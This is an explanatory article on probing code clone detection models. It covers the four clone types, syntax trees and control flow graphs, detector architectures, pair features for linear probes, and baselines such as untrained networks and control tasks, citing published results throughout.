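# Probing Code Clone Detection Models: What Classifiers Trained on Their Embeddings Can Show

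## What are code clones, and what does it mean to probe a model that detects them?

Code clones are pieces of source code that are identical or similar, or that do the same thing. They often come from copying and pasting. Others appear when two programmers write the same logic independently, or when a language lacks a feature for reusing code, as C lacks templates. Clones matter most in maintenance, because whoever finds a fault in one copy has to find and check the others. Clone detectors automate that search, and many recent ones are neural networks. To decide whether two pieces of code are clones, such a network first computes vectors of numbers, called embeddings, from the code. Probing is a way to find out what information those embeddings hold. A researcher trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the code from the embedding alone, and measures how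 often its predictions are right.

### Four types of clone

Zakeri-Nasrabadi, Parsa and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic literature review on source code similarity measurement and clone detection*, quote a widely accepted definition under which two snippets are clones if they are similar "according to some definition of similarity". That leaves nearly everything open, and the field fills the gap with a scale of four types. The following Python function, which adds up the positive numbers in a list, can illustrate all of them:

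```python
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > 0:
            s = s + p
    return s
```

A type 1 clone differs from the original only in comments, spacing and layout, so pasting this function into another file and adding a comment produces one. A type 2 clone keeps the structure but changes names, data types or literal values:

```python
def add_up(xs):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
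        if x > 0:
            t = t + x
    return t
```

In a type 3 clone, someone has also added, removed or modified statements. Here the copy has gained a line that caps the result at 100:

```python
def add_up(xs):
    t = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            t = t + x
    t = min(t, 100)
    return t
```

A type 4 clone, or semantic clone, does the same thing as the original with different code. This version replaces the loop with a function that calls itself:

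```python
def credit(v):
    if not v:
        return 0
    return max(v[0], 0) + credit(v[1:])
```

The word "clone" can mean that two pieces of code look alike or that they behave the same, and either can be true without the other. The capped copy looks almost exactly like the original but returns a different answer whenever the sum exceeds 100. The recursive version returns the same answer as the original for every list of numbers, even though its code looks nothing like the original's.

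Researchers also define the clone types differently. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) requires only similar syntax for type 3, which includes the capped copy. *Improving Source Code Similarity Detection Through GraphCodeBERT and Integration of Additional Features* (Martinez-Gil, 2024) describes type 3 clones as functionally equivalent, which excludes it. Type 4 is harder to settle because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. Martinez-Gil approximates the answer by running both programs on a fixed set of test inputs and counting how often their outputs agree.

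### A program as a tree and as a graph

Many probes are trained to recover a program's structure, which computer scientists usually draw in one of two ways. An abstract syntax tree (AST) shows how statements and expressions nest. For `total`, the root is the function definition. Its children are the parameter and three statements in order: an assignment, a `for` loop and a `return`. The loop node's children are the variable `p`, the list `prices` and an `if` statement. The `if` contains a comparison (`p > 0`) and an assignment, whose right-hand side is an addition with `s` and `p` as its leaves. The tree omits comments and spacing. The renamed copy's tree has the same shape but different names, and the capped copy's tree has one extra branch. The recursive version's tree has no loop node.

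A control flow graph (CFG) shows which statements can run after each statement. The graph for `total` has five nodes and six edges. An edge leads from `s = 0` to the loop test, which checks whether there is another price. If there is none, control passes to `return s`. If there is one, control passes to the test `p > 0`. When that test succeeds, `s = s + p` runs before control returns to the loop test; otherwise control returns there directly. Cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how much a program branches, is the number of edges minus the number of nodes plus two, which for `total` is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. The recursive version contains a single decision and has a complexity of 2. The two programs in a type 4 clone pair can therefore differ in tree, graph and complexity, and a detector that matched structure alone would miss them.

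### Two designs of clone detector

One design encodes the programs separately. The same network runs twice, once on each program, and a further component compares the two embeddings. *Oreo* (2018) is an early example: two identical subnetworks process the feature vectors of two methods, and a comparator network turns their outputs into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of a clone pair. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond*, used a much simpler comparison. With $u$ and $v$ as the embeddings of the two programs, their detector computes

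$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot (u - v) + b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Most of the work happens in the encoder. ASTNN, one of eight encoders they compared, cuts the syntax tree into one subtree per statement, encodes each subtree, runs a recurrent network over the sequence in source order, and keeps the largest value in each position of the resulting vectors. What comes out is a single embedding for the whole program.

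The other design takes both programs as a single input. Martinez-Gil fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, a transformer pretrained on source code and its data flow, on inputs that consist of a start marker, one program, a separator and the other program. In a transformer, the vector for each token draws on the vectors of all the other tokens, so the network can match a variable in one program with its counterpart in the other. The vector at the start marker, which has 768 numbers, comes to represent the pair, and a linear layer uses it to predict whether the programs are clones. Martinez-Gil preferred this design because it gave slightly higher validation accuracy. Large language models also fit this design when the prompt contains both programs, as in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025), which tested five of them.

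Comparing many pairs takes far more computation when a model reads each pair jointly than when it encodes each item separately. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) calculates that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 runs of a joint model, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time, while separate encoding takes 10,000 runs and about five seconds. The number of runs would be the same for 10,000 programs. *You Augment Me* (2024) reports that joint models are also slower but more accurate in code search, where each pair is a query and a piece of code.

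When a model encodes two programs separately, each program's embedding does not depend on the other program. A researcher can probe one embedding for a property of that program, or combine the two into a pair feature, such as their difference, and probe for a relation between the programs. In a joint model, the vectors mix information from both programs from the first attention layer onward. This suits questions about the pair but makes results about a single program harder to interpret. If the programs are clones, for example, a probe for whether program A contains a loop might succeed by using information from program B.

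Feeding the joint model one program at a time only partly solves this problem, because the model was trained only on pairs. Reimers and Gurevych give another reason for caution. They passed single sentences through BERT, a transformer pretrained on English, and compared the start-marker vectors by cosine similarity. Across seven benchmarks, the similarities had an average correlation of 0.29 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 when they simply averaged older word vectors. Cosine similarity is a crude measure, though, and a trained probe might still find information that it misses.

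### Why a correct verdict is not enough

Suppose a detector correctly labels `total` and `credit` a clone pair. It might have based that label on what the two functions compute, or on a bit of syntax they share. In real code, it might also have used names that both authors happened to choose.

Xu and colleagues show that clone detectors can depend heavily on identifier names. They took a program from the Google Code Jam contest and consistently renamed 15 of its identifiers, such as `numCases` to `lie`, without changing what the program computes. Two transformers trained as clone detectors, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, had correctly classified all 21 clone pairs that contained the original program. After the renaming, both classified all 21 as non-clones. Edits could also make non-clones pass as clones. When the researchers replaced expressions such as `i` with `i - 0` in a second program,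 the number of non-clone pairs that GraphCodeBERT classified correctly fell from 283 to 203.

These two programs were picked as illustrations, but the wider results agree with them. Xu and colleagues applied 51 kinds of behaviour-preserving rewrite to three datasets. Before the rewrites, 25 combinations of dataset and conventional detector (one not based on prompting a language model) had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 90%. The rewrites lowered 21 of those scores by at least ten points. CodeBERT's F1 score on the contest programs fell from 94% to 20%.

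Tests of this kind change the input and check whether the detector's prediction changes. They show that names matter to these detectors, but not what happens to other information, such as loop structure. The embeddings of a renamed program may lack that structure, or they may contain it but the output layer gives it too little weight. An encoder that discards structure needs different training, while one that preserves it may only need a better output layer. Telling these cases apart requires examining the embeddings.

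### What a probe is

A probe might be trained to predict whether a function contains a loop, a property called the target. The researcher freezes the detector's weights, runs several thousand functions through it, and records one layer's output for each. A parser labels each function according to whether it contains a loop. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the recorded vectors and tests it on functions left out of training. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the detector is $f$, its output at layer $l$ for an input $x$ is $f_l(x)$, and the probe is $g$, which maps $f_l(x)$ to a prediction $\hat{z}$ of the target.

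The simplest choice for $g$ is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. For a yes-or-no target this is

$$g(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad h = f_l(x),$$

and with an embedding of 768 entries it has 769 numbers to learn. It cannot work out much for itself, so success suggests that the embedding already presents the information in an accessible form. Researchers often repeat the exercise at every layer. *LPASS* (2025), which applies linear probes to language models used for finding security flaws in code, describes this as the usual arrangement and gives the number of lines in a piece of code as a typical target.

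Fine-tuning also starts from a trained model and a set of labels, but it changes the model's weights. Successfully fine-tuning a clone detector to recognise loops shows that the network can learn this task, but it also changes the embeddings the detector used to detect clones.

The detector's own output layer can be confused with a probe because the two can have the same form. In Martinez-Gil's baseline, the output layer is a single linear layer. That layer was trained together with the network beneath it to distinguish clone pairs from non-clone pairs, and it produces the detector's verdict. A probe is trained afterwards to predict whatever target the researcher picks, and removing it doesn't change any verdict. Belinkov considers this separation a main limitation of probing, because a probe can find information in an embedding that the model never uses.

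### From images and sentences to code

Belinkov traces the idea to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term "probe" for a linear classifier attached to a hidden layer in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image recognition and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Training the probes did not affect the model. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error in predicting an image's class fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The probes predicted the same classes as the network, but Alain and Bengio noted that they could be trained on any other set of labels.

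Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) took up that possibility for language in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, training classifiers to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from its embedding. Even when the embedding was just an average of word vectors, which doesn't explicitly record length, a classifier picked the right one of eight length bands 45% to 65% of the time, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common band. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, extended the set to ten tasks, including the depth of the syntax tree and the tense of the main verb. They wanted simple tasks because success on a complex task reveals little about how a system achieves it, which also applies to clone detection. They cite a test of whether one sentence logically entails another,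 on which a system can get good accuracy just by checking for negation words.

Probing reached code a few years later. Karmakar and Robbes (2021), in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, found it "almost absent" for models of source code; the one earlier case they knew of had a single target, the programming language. They built four tasks from Java methods, with 10,000 examples each and equal numbers in every class:

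- **Code length:** which of five bands the number of tokens falls into.
- **AST node tagging:** which of 20 node types a piece of code has in the syntax tree.
- **Cyclomatic complexity:** a value from 0 to 9.
- **Invalid type detection:** whether the code contains a misspelled data type.

They trained linear probes on the frozen layers of four models. BERT had seen only English text, CodeBERT and CodeBERTa had seen code and its documentation, and GraphCodeBERT had seen data flow as well. The probes reached these accuracies, in percent:

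| Target | Chance | BERT | CodeBERT | CodeBERTa | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code length | 20.00 | 76.05 | 68.15 | 70.35 | 71.10 |
| AST node tagging | 5.00 | 89.90 | 89.45 | 92.55 | 85.50 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10.00 | 42.65 | 41.40 | 40.80 | 46.70 |
| Invalid type detection | 50.00 | 86.85 | 93.85 | 90.10 | 97.20 |

Every figure is far above chance, even for BERT, which had no training on code. BERT came first on length and second on both syntax-tree node tagging and complexity. An accuracy of 90% on node tagging is therefore poor evidence that training on code taught a model syntax. Karmakar and Robbes were surprised by the narrow margins and suspected that the code models had encoded these properties less well than expected. Detecting invalid types was the only task on which all three code models clearly beat BERT, and GraphCodeBERT did better on it with 100 training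 examples than BERT did with 10,000. Karmakar and Robbes classed this task as semantic, but they made the invalid examples by swapping neighbouring letters in type names, so a probe could do well by detecting unfamiliar spellings.

Later studies of pretrained code models added targets such as data flow and semantic equivalence, according to *DeepCodeProbe* (2024), which applied probing to clone detectors. The four original tasks each concern a single program. Conneau and colleagues had earlier limited their tasks to single sentences because results from one embedding are easier to interpret, but whether two programs are clones depends on both.

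## How is a probe for a pair of programs built?

To probe for a property that depends on two programs, a researcher must combine two embeddings into a single input. The rest of the procedure resembles ordinary probing. The researcher picks a target, runs the programs through the frozen detector, takes the token vectors from one layer and pools them into one vector per program. The researcher then combines the two vectors into a pair feature and trains a probe to predict the target from it. Every step can change the result, and a badly chosen pair feature can make the probe fail even when the embeddings contain the relevant information.

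### Single-program and relational targets

Whether a function contains a loop is a single-program target because the answer depends on that function alone, while whether two functions are clones is a relational target. High accuracy on one kind of target is little evidence of high accuracy on the other. For example, an encoder could give all programs that behave alike the same vector, including `total`, which uses a loop, and `credit`, which is recursive. Its embeddings would be ideal for detecting clones, but no probe could tell from them which of the two functions has the loop. An encoder that recorded only the number of loops would let a probe detect loops, but its embeddings would be poor for detecting clones.

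Real models can differ in this way too. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 14 embedding models on solutions to programming contests. They trained small probes to predict a solution's algorithm tags, such as "dynamic programming", from its embedding. They also ranked solutions in other programming languages by their cosine similarity to a given solution, and counted how often at least one of the top ten solved the same problem. Probes on Llama-Embed-8B and Qwen3-0.6B predicted the tags almost equally well, each with an average F1 score of 0.45, but the ranking succeeded for 14% of solutions with Llama-Embed-8B and 94% with Qwen3-0.6B. This gap could not be predicted from the tag scores, though a trained probe might narrow it, since the ranking involved no training.

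A task's name does not always show whether its target concerns one program or a pair. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) includes a task meant to test whether models can distinguish "computationally equivalent codes from other codes". The data are 934 Python submissions to one contest problem, and the probe predicts whether each was accepted or rejected. The probe receives only one program at a time, so this is a single-program target, and success would show only that the embedding helps to identify correct solutions to that problem.

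### Choosing a layer

The best layer to probe depends on what the probe predicts. In the models that Troshin and Chirkova probed, layers 4 to 10 usually gave the best results for syntax and data flow, while the last layers were best for predicting a variable's name. They attribute the variable-name result to pretraining, where the last layers have to fill in hidden tokens. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes for a program's semantic tags did best slightly past the middle of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, while probes could identify the programming language throughout the network.

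A layer that works well for predicting a property of one program may be the wrong one for predicting whether two programs are clones. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found that embeddings from layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B were the best for detecting clones, although a linear probe for syntax-tree node types was least accurate around the same layer. The encoder's final output is the natural choice for studying what information is available to a detector's comparison component, because the component receives only that output.

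Researchers who try every layer and report the best one need to choose it on separate data from the data they use to measure its accuracy. Suppose twelve layers are equally good, and each layer's measured accuracy has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. If those errors are independent, the best of the twelve will look about three points better than it is. Troshin and Chirkova avoid this by splitting their data into four parts, choosing the layer on one part and averaging the results on the other three.

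### Pooling tokens into one vector

A transformer produces a vector for every token, and often splits a long name such as `getStatus` into several tokens. Mean pooling averages the vectors. If layer $l$ gives the vectors $h_1, \dots, h_m$ for a program's $m$ tokens, the program's embedding is

$$u = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i.$$

Another option is to keep only the vector at a special marker, usually the one at the start. In models that read from left to right, such as most large language models, a start marker is useless because its vector contains no information about the text after it, so researchers use the last token instead. For example, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) trains logistic regression on the vector at the last token of a prompt that asks a model to judge a program, where the model generates its verdict.

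The choice of pooling method can matter less when a classifier is trained on the vectors than when they are compared by cosine similarity. In Reimers and Gurevych's cosine test, the correlation with human ratings was 0.29 for BERT's start-marker vectors and 0.55 for mean pooling. When they trained logistic regression on the same two kinds of vector for seven sentence classification tasks, the average accuracies were 84.7% for the start marker and 84.9% for mean pooling. They attribute this to cosine similarity treating every entry equally, while a trained classifier can give more weight to the useful ones.

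Some clone detectors have their own pooling step, such as ASTNN's, which keeps the largest value in each position. A probe on the output of that step tests what information reaches the comparison. If the researcher instead averages the hidden states that enter this step, the probe may find information that the detector's own pooling discards. Length limits can also remove information. Troshin and Chirkova truncated every program to 512 tokens, so if two programs differ only beyond that point, no pooling method can recover the difference.

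### Combining the two vectors

With $u$ and $v$ as the embeddings of the two programs, each with $d$ entries, these are the usual pair features:

| Pair feature | Formula | Number of entries | Unchanged if the programs swap places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | $[u; v]$ | $2d$ | No |
| Signed difference | $u - v$ | $d$ | No, every sign flips |
| Absolute difference | $\lvert u - v \rvert$ | $d$ | Yes |
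| Elementwise product | $u \odot v$ | $d$ | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | $\dfrac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$ | 1 | Yes |

The absolute difference and the product work entry by entry, so the third entry of $\lvert u - v \rvert$ is $\lvert u_3 - v_3 \rvert$. The clone relation is symmetric, so if A is a clone of B, then B is a clone of A. But a probe whose input changes when the two programs are swapped can make two different predictions about the same pair.

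A detector that takes both programs as one input doesn't need a pair feature, because the vector at its start marker already represents the pair.

### Why adding two scores cannot test for a match

Concatenation looks like the safest choice, since it keeps everything in both embeddings. With a linear probe it has a serious flaw, which a tiny example makes visible. Let each embedding have a single entry, 0 or 1, and let two programs be a clone pair exactly when their entries match. A linear probe on $[u; v]$ computes the score

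$$s(u, v) = w_1 u + w_2 v + b$$

and predicts "clone" when the score is positive. Whatever the weights are,

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b = s(0,1) + s(1,0).$$

To get all four cases right, the probe would need positive scores for (0,0) and (1,1) and negative scores for (0,1) and (1,0). The left side would then be positive and the right side negative, although they are equal. At most three of the four cases can come out right. The table shows one probe that manages three, with $w_1 = w_2 = -1$ and $b = 0.5$, next to a probe on the absolute difference that computes $0.5 - \lvert u - v \rvert$:

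| $u$ | $v$ | Correct label | Score from $[u; v]$ | Score from $\lvert u - v \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | clone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | clone | −1.5 (wrong) | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | non-clone | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | non-clone | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In practice the probe would do worse than three out of four. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression on $[u; v]$ learns weights of zero and gives every pair a probability of 0.5. A researcher might conclude that the embeddings contain nothing about clones, even though subtracting one embedding from the other would show which pairs are clones.

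The same argument works for embeddings of any size. A linear probe on a concatenation gives each program a score of its own and adds the two. Let A and B be one clone pair and C and D another, with different behaviour. Then

$$s(A,B) + s(C,D) = s(A,D) + s(C,B),$$

so the probe must misclassify at least one of these four pairs, however much the model encodes. In general, then, a linear probe on a concatenation cannot test whether two programs match.

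The signed difference doesn't help, because a linear probe on $u - v$ is a linear probe on $[u; v]$ with $w_2 = -w_1$. Swapping the programs also turns the score $w \cdot (u - v) + b$ into $-w \cdot (u - v) + b$, so the two scores add up to $2b$. Two identical programs have a difference of zero and a score of $b$, which must be positive if exact copies are to count as clones. But then every non-clone pair wrongly gets a positive score in at least one of its two orders. The clone classifier of Han and colleagues has this form, and training the encoder cannot remove this error. Such a detector can still score well on a dataset that lists each pair in only one order.

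### What a linear probe learns instead

A probe that cannot compare two items may still beat chance by using information about each one separately. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) found this with classifiers that received the vectors of two words, concatenated or subtracted, and had to predict whether the first word entails the second, as "cat" entails "animal".

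The classifiers were also tested on mismatched pairs, such as "banana" with "animal", made by recombining the correct pairs from the test data. A classifier that had learned the relation should reject these. Across datasets and settings, the share of mismatched pairs the classifiers accepted was about 0.935 times the share of correct pairs they accepted, so they could barely tell the two apart. They had mostly learned whether the second word was a typical category. A classifier that saw only the second word came within five points of the best F1 score on four of the five datasets.

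A probe for code can use the same shortcut if some programs appear mostly in clone pairs, because it can learn to recognise those programs. A researcher can apply the mismatch test here too, by recombining programs from clone pairs into non-clone pairs and checking whether the probe classifies the new pairs as non-clones.

Troshin and Chirkova provide evidence from code models, though for pairs of tokens within one program. Their probe took the concatenated embeddings of two tokens in a Java method and classified the data flow between them as "comes from", "computed from" or no connection. In the line `s = s + p`, for instance, the `s` on the left is computed from `p`. Linear probes had an error of about 16% to 17% on the encoders of two models, PLBART and CodeT5. Troshin and Chirkova then repeated all eight of their tasks with a three-layer neural network as the probe. It did clearly better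 than the linear probe on data flow and about the same on the other seven tasks.

This is expected from the arithmetic, since data flow was the only task that depended on a relation between two vectors, and a network with hidden layers can compare them. The experiment does not prove that this was the reason, because Troshin and Chirkova did not try a linear probe on other pair features, and a larger probe can also learn more by itself. Researchers check for that with control tasks that use random labels. The linear probe still beat a baseline that always guessed the most common connection for the two tokens. A token's vector also carries information about its surroundings, so one vector may contain part of the answer.

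### Choosing a pair feature

The absolute difference works for the matching example, but it can discard information that other examples need. Suppose each embedding has two entries, and two programs are clones when the sums of their entries are equal. Then (1,0) and (0,1) form a clone pair, while (1,1) and (0,0) form a non-clone pair. The absolute difference is (1,1) for both pairs, and the elementwise product is (0,0) for both. No probe of any size can separate the pairs using those two features, because its inputs are identical. The concatenation keeps the necessary information, but only a nonlinear probe can extract it. Therefore, if a linear probe on $\lvert u - v \rvert$ fails, the embeddings may still encode the clone relation.

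Researchers who work with sentences usually combine several features. *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018), a toolkit for evaluating frozen sentence embeddings, gives the classifier $[u; v; \lvert u - v \rvert; u \odot v]$, which makes 3,072 inputs when each embedding has 768 entries. The classifier is either logistic regression or a network with one hidden layer. In a clone probe, including $u$ and $v$ again lets the probe score each program separately. A linear probe on $\lvert u - v \rvert$ and $u \odot v$ alone gives the same answer in both orders and has fewer ways to succeed without comparing the programs.

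Experiments with text suggest that the absolute difference matters most, but they are only indirect evidence about frozen embeddings. Reimers and Gurevych trained BERT together with a linear classifier on sentence pairs, discarded the classifier, and measured how well the cosine similarity of the new embeddings agreed with human ratings. The correlation was 0.66 when the classifier had received $[u; v]$ during training and 0.81 when it had also received $\lvert u - v \rvert$. *Advancing Semantic Textual Similarity Modeling* (2024) reports that the same addition raised the score from 0.53 to 0.76. In both cases the encoder could adapt to the pair feature, unlike a frozen one. With document embeddings, *Pairwise Multi-Class Document Classification for Semantic Relations between Wikipedia Articles* (2020) found that the absolute difference was the most important component for every method except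 the older Doc2vec, where it slightly lowered the score. An encoder trained through a subtraction probably learns to put comparable information in the same entry of both vectors. Nothing in the training of other encoders particularly encourages this, so it makes sense to try more than one pair feature on them.

### Cosine similarity as a probe with one parameter

The smallest possible probe for clones computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and predicts "clone" if it exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

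$$\cos(u, v) > \delta.$$

Only the threshold $\delta$ has to be learned. Yin and colleagues used this method with mean pooling and chose the threshold on a validation set. They call the setting "zero-shot" because they did not fine-tune the model, but choosing the best threshold is a form of training, since it requires labelled pairs. The threshold also doesn't carry over between models. *LSem2Vec* (2024) detects clones by comparing embeddings of text that a language model produces about each program. Its best threshold was 0.55 with an English embedding model and 0.7 with a Chinese one.

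A probe that only sets a threshold on cosine similarity has one adjustable number, so it can hardly learn the task by itself. If it works, the model must already place clones closer together than non-clones. But it may fail simply because cosine similarity gives equal weight to hundreds of irrelevant entries in the embeddings. It is still a useful comparison, since Levy and colleagues found that a cosine threshold beat every trained classifier they tested on two of their five datasets.

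### Training and testing

A dataset of pairs takes more care to assemble than one of single programs. For example, 100 contest problems with ten solutions each give 1,000 programs, which form 499,500 pairs. Only 4,500 of these are clone pairs, so a probe that always predicts "non-clone" would be right 99% of the time. Researchers can sample equal numbers of clone and non-clone pairs, or report a measure such as F1 that accounts for the imbalance.

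Splitting the pairs at random is also risky, because the same program can then appear in both training and test pairs. When Levy and colleagues split their word pairs at random, a classifier given only the identity of the second word reached an F1 score of 0.96 on one dataset, and adding information about the word's meaning did not raise the score. They then divided the words into training and test sets and discarded every pair that contained a word from each set, which removed about half of the data. For code, the equivalent is to divide the programs before forming pairs. Sun and colleagues also kept all solutions to the same problem on the same side of the split for their algorithm tags.

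Conneau and Kiela recommend using validation data to tune the probe's penalty on large weights. If the pair feature depends on order, the researcher can train the probe on each pair in both orders, then check whether it gives the same answer when the two programs in a test pair are swapped.

### Clone type and edit distance

The coarsest relational target is whether two programs are clones. A probe could also be trained to predict the clone type or the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one program's text into the other's. Either would show in more detail what an embedding keeps about the relation between the programs. No published study appears to have trained a probe for either target.

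The closest existing work does not train such a probe. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) applies fixed rules to three similarity scores to assign clone types to pairs of skills, which are packages of text and code for AI agents. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite short programs without changing their behaviour, producing 4,500 pairs that passed the same tests. They grouped the pairs by how much of the code had changed. For all 14 embedding models and all five kinds of rewrite, the average cosine distance between original and rewrite grew with the size of the edit. Edit distance is therefore a promising target, but a trend in averages does not show that a probe could estimate edit distance for an individual pair.

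A probe for edit distance would also need to be compared with a baseline model that receives only the two programs' lengths. If edit distance counts inserted, deleted and replaced tokens, it is at least the difference between those lengths. Karmakar and Robbes found that a linear probe could identify which of five length bands a method belonged to about 70% of the time, so a probe for edit distance could owe some of its accuracy to length.

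## What does a probe's accuracy show, whether high or low?

A probe's accuracy depends on what the embeddings contain, how easy the target is to predict without them, and how much the probe can learn by itself. High accuracy therefore means little until a researcher has measured what simpler methods achieve on the same data. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a probe can miss information that the embeddings contain.

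### When 95% means little

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher probes a clone detector on 1,000 test pairs, of which 850 are non-clones and 150 are clones, and the probe labels 950 of them correctly. The researcher then tries three ways of making the same predictions without the trained detector:

| Method | Correct pairs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always answer "non-clone" | 850 |
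| Classifier that sees only the programs' lengths and how many words they share | 920 |
| Same probe on the same network with random weights | 940 |
| Probe on the trained detector | 950 |

Always giving the most frequent answer yields 85% accuracy, and a classifier with no information about programming reaches 92%. Training the detector adds ten correct pairs over the untrained baseline, but that gain may be due to chance. Suppose the probe on the trained detector and the untrained baseline disagree on 50 pairs, and the probe is right on 30 of them. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five.

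The 95% accuracy also does not show which pairs the probe gets wrong. If all 50 errors are clones labelled as non-clones, the probe misses a third of the clones. A test set with equal numbers of clones and non-clones would lower the most-frequent-answer baseline to 50%, but length and shared words could still predict the label.

### Surface features

A probe's advantage over a baseline that uses only surface features of the text can depend on the source of the test data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) measured this advantage for probes that predict from a language model's hidden states whether a prompt is harmful. It reported AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. On XSTest, a benchmark where harmful and harmless prompts both contain alarming words, probes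 on four models scored between 0.878 and 0.931. The best text-only classifier scored 0.728, and prompt length alone scored 0.508.

The same probes and text classifier were then tested on OR-Bench, whose prompts came from other writers using a different method. The text classifier's score fell to 0.640. The probes' scores dropped by more, to between 0.669 and 0.840, and for one of the four models the probe's lead shrank to 0.03. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar drop for probes that predict a writer's language proficiency, and attributes it to the probes having picked up on the language and topic of the texts.

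For clone pairs, the obvious surface features are the difference in length and the shares of tokens and identifier names that the two programs have in common. Names should have a separate baseline because renaming strongly affected the detectors that Xu and colleagues tested.

### The untrained baseline

Probes often do well on embeddings from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on its second. When an untrained network replaced those layers, accuracy was still 96.3%. The untrained network received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so this baseline measures only what training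 adds in the contextual layers.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) explains that random networks beat chance because inputs with similar vectors stay similar after a random transformation. The effect should be strong for clones. An untrained network gives each token an arbitrary vector, but uses the same vector wherever that token occurs. If the researcher averages these vectors, two programs that share most of their tokens get similar averages, and exact copies get identical ones. The absolute difference $\lvert u - v \rvert$ then works much like a count of shared words, which is enough to recognise type 1 clones and many lightly edited copies.

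Random networks also differ from one another, so a single untrained baseline can mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon that seemed to respond to human emotions. In the paper's own example, a simple probe on a BERT model with random weights predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance. The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on $B$ random versions of the network and counting how many do at least as well as the trained model. If none does, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 random networks are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. When applied to probing, the test removed some false discoveries and made others look much smaller.

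Probes can perform much better on a trained model than on the same network with random weights. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of probe separated true from false statements about animals perfectly (AUC 1.0) when they read layer 12 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, but their AUCs were only 0.50 to 0.58 when the network had random weights. True and false statements of this kind use much the same words, which probably explains why the untrained network helped so little. By the same reasoning, the untrained baseline should be easiest to beat on semantic clones whose code has little in common, provided that the non-clone pairs share as many words as the clone pairs do.

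### Control tasks and selectivity

The untrained baseline changes the embeddings and keeps the task. Hewitt and Liang also did the reverse: they kept ELMo's embeddings and replaced the task with one that has nothing to do with language. For their control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags. "Dog" might become a preposition, and it then keeps that tag in every sentence. No grammatical knowledge helps with this task. A probe can only recognise each word and memorise its tag, so its accuracy indicates how much it can learn by itself. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

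| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the large network learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's embeddings were organised by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the most common way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

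Selectivity can also distinguish embeddings whose probes are almost equally accurate. A probe on ELMo's second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than one on the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 compared with 20.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe on the untrained network relies on word identity, which is harder to read from ELMo's second layer, so a probe there has to use something that ELMo learned.

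That comparison also reveals a weakness of the method. If the control score depends on how easily a probe can read word identity from the embedding, it does not measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem when it used a learned prompt instead of a separate classifier. The prompt scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but other experiments in the same paper suggested otherwise.

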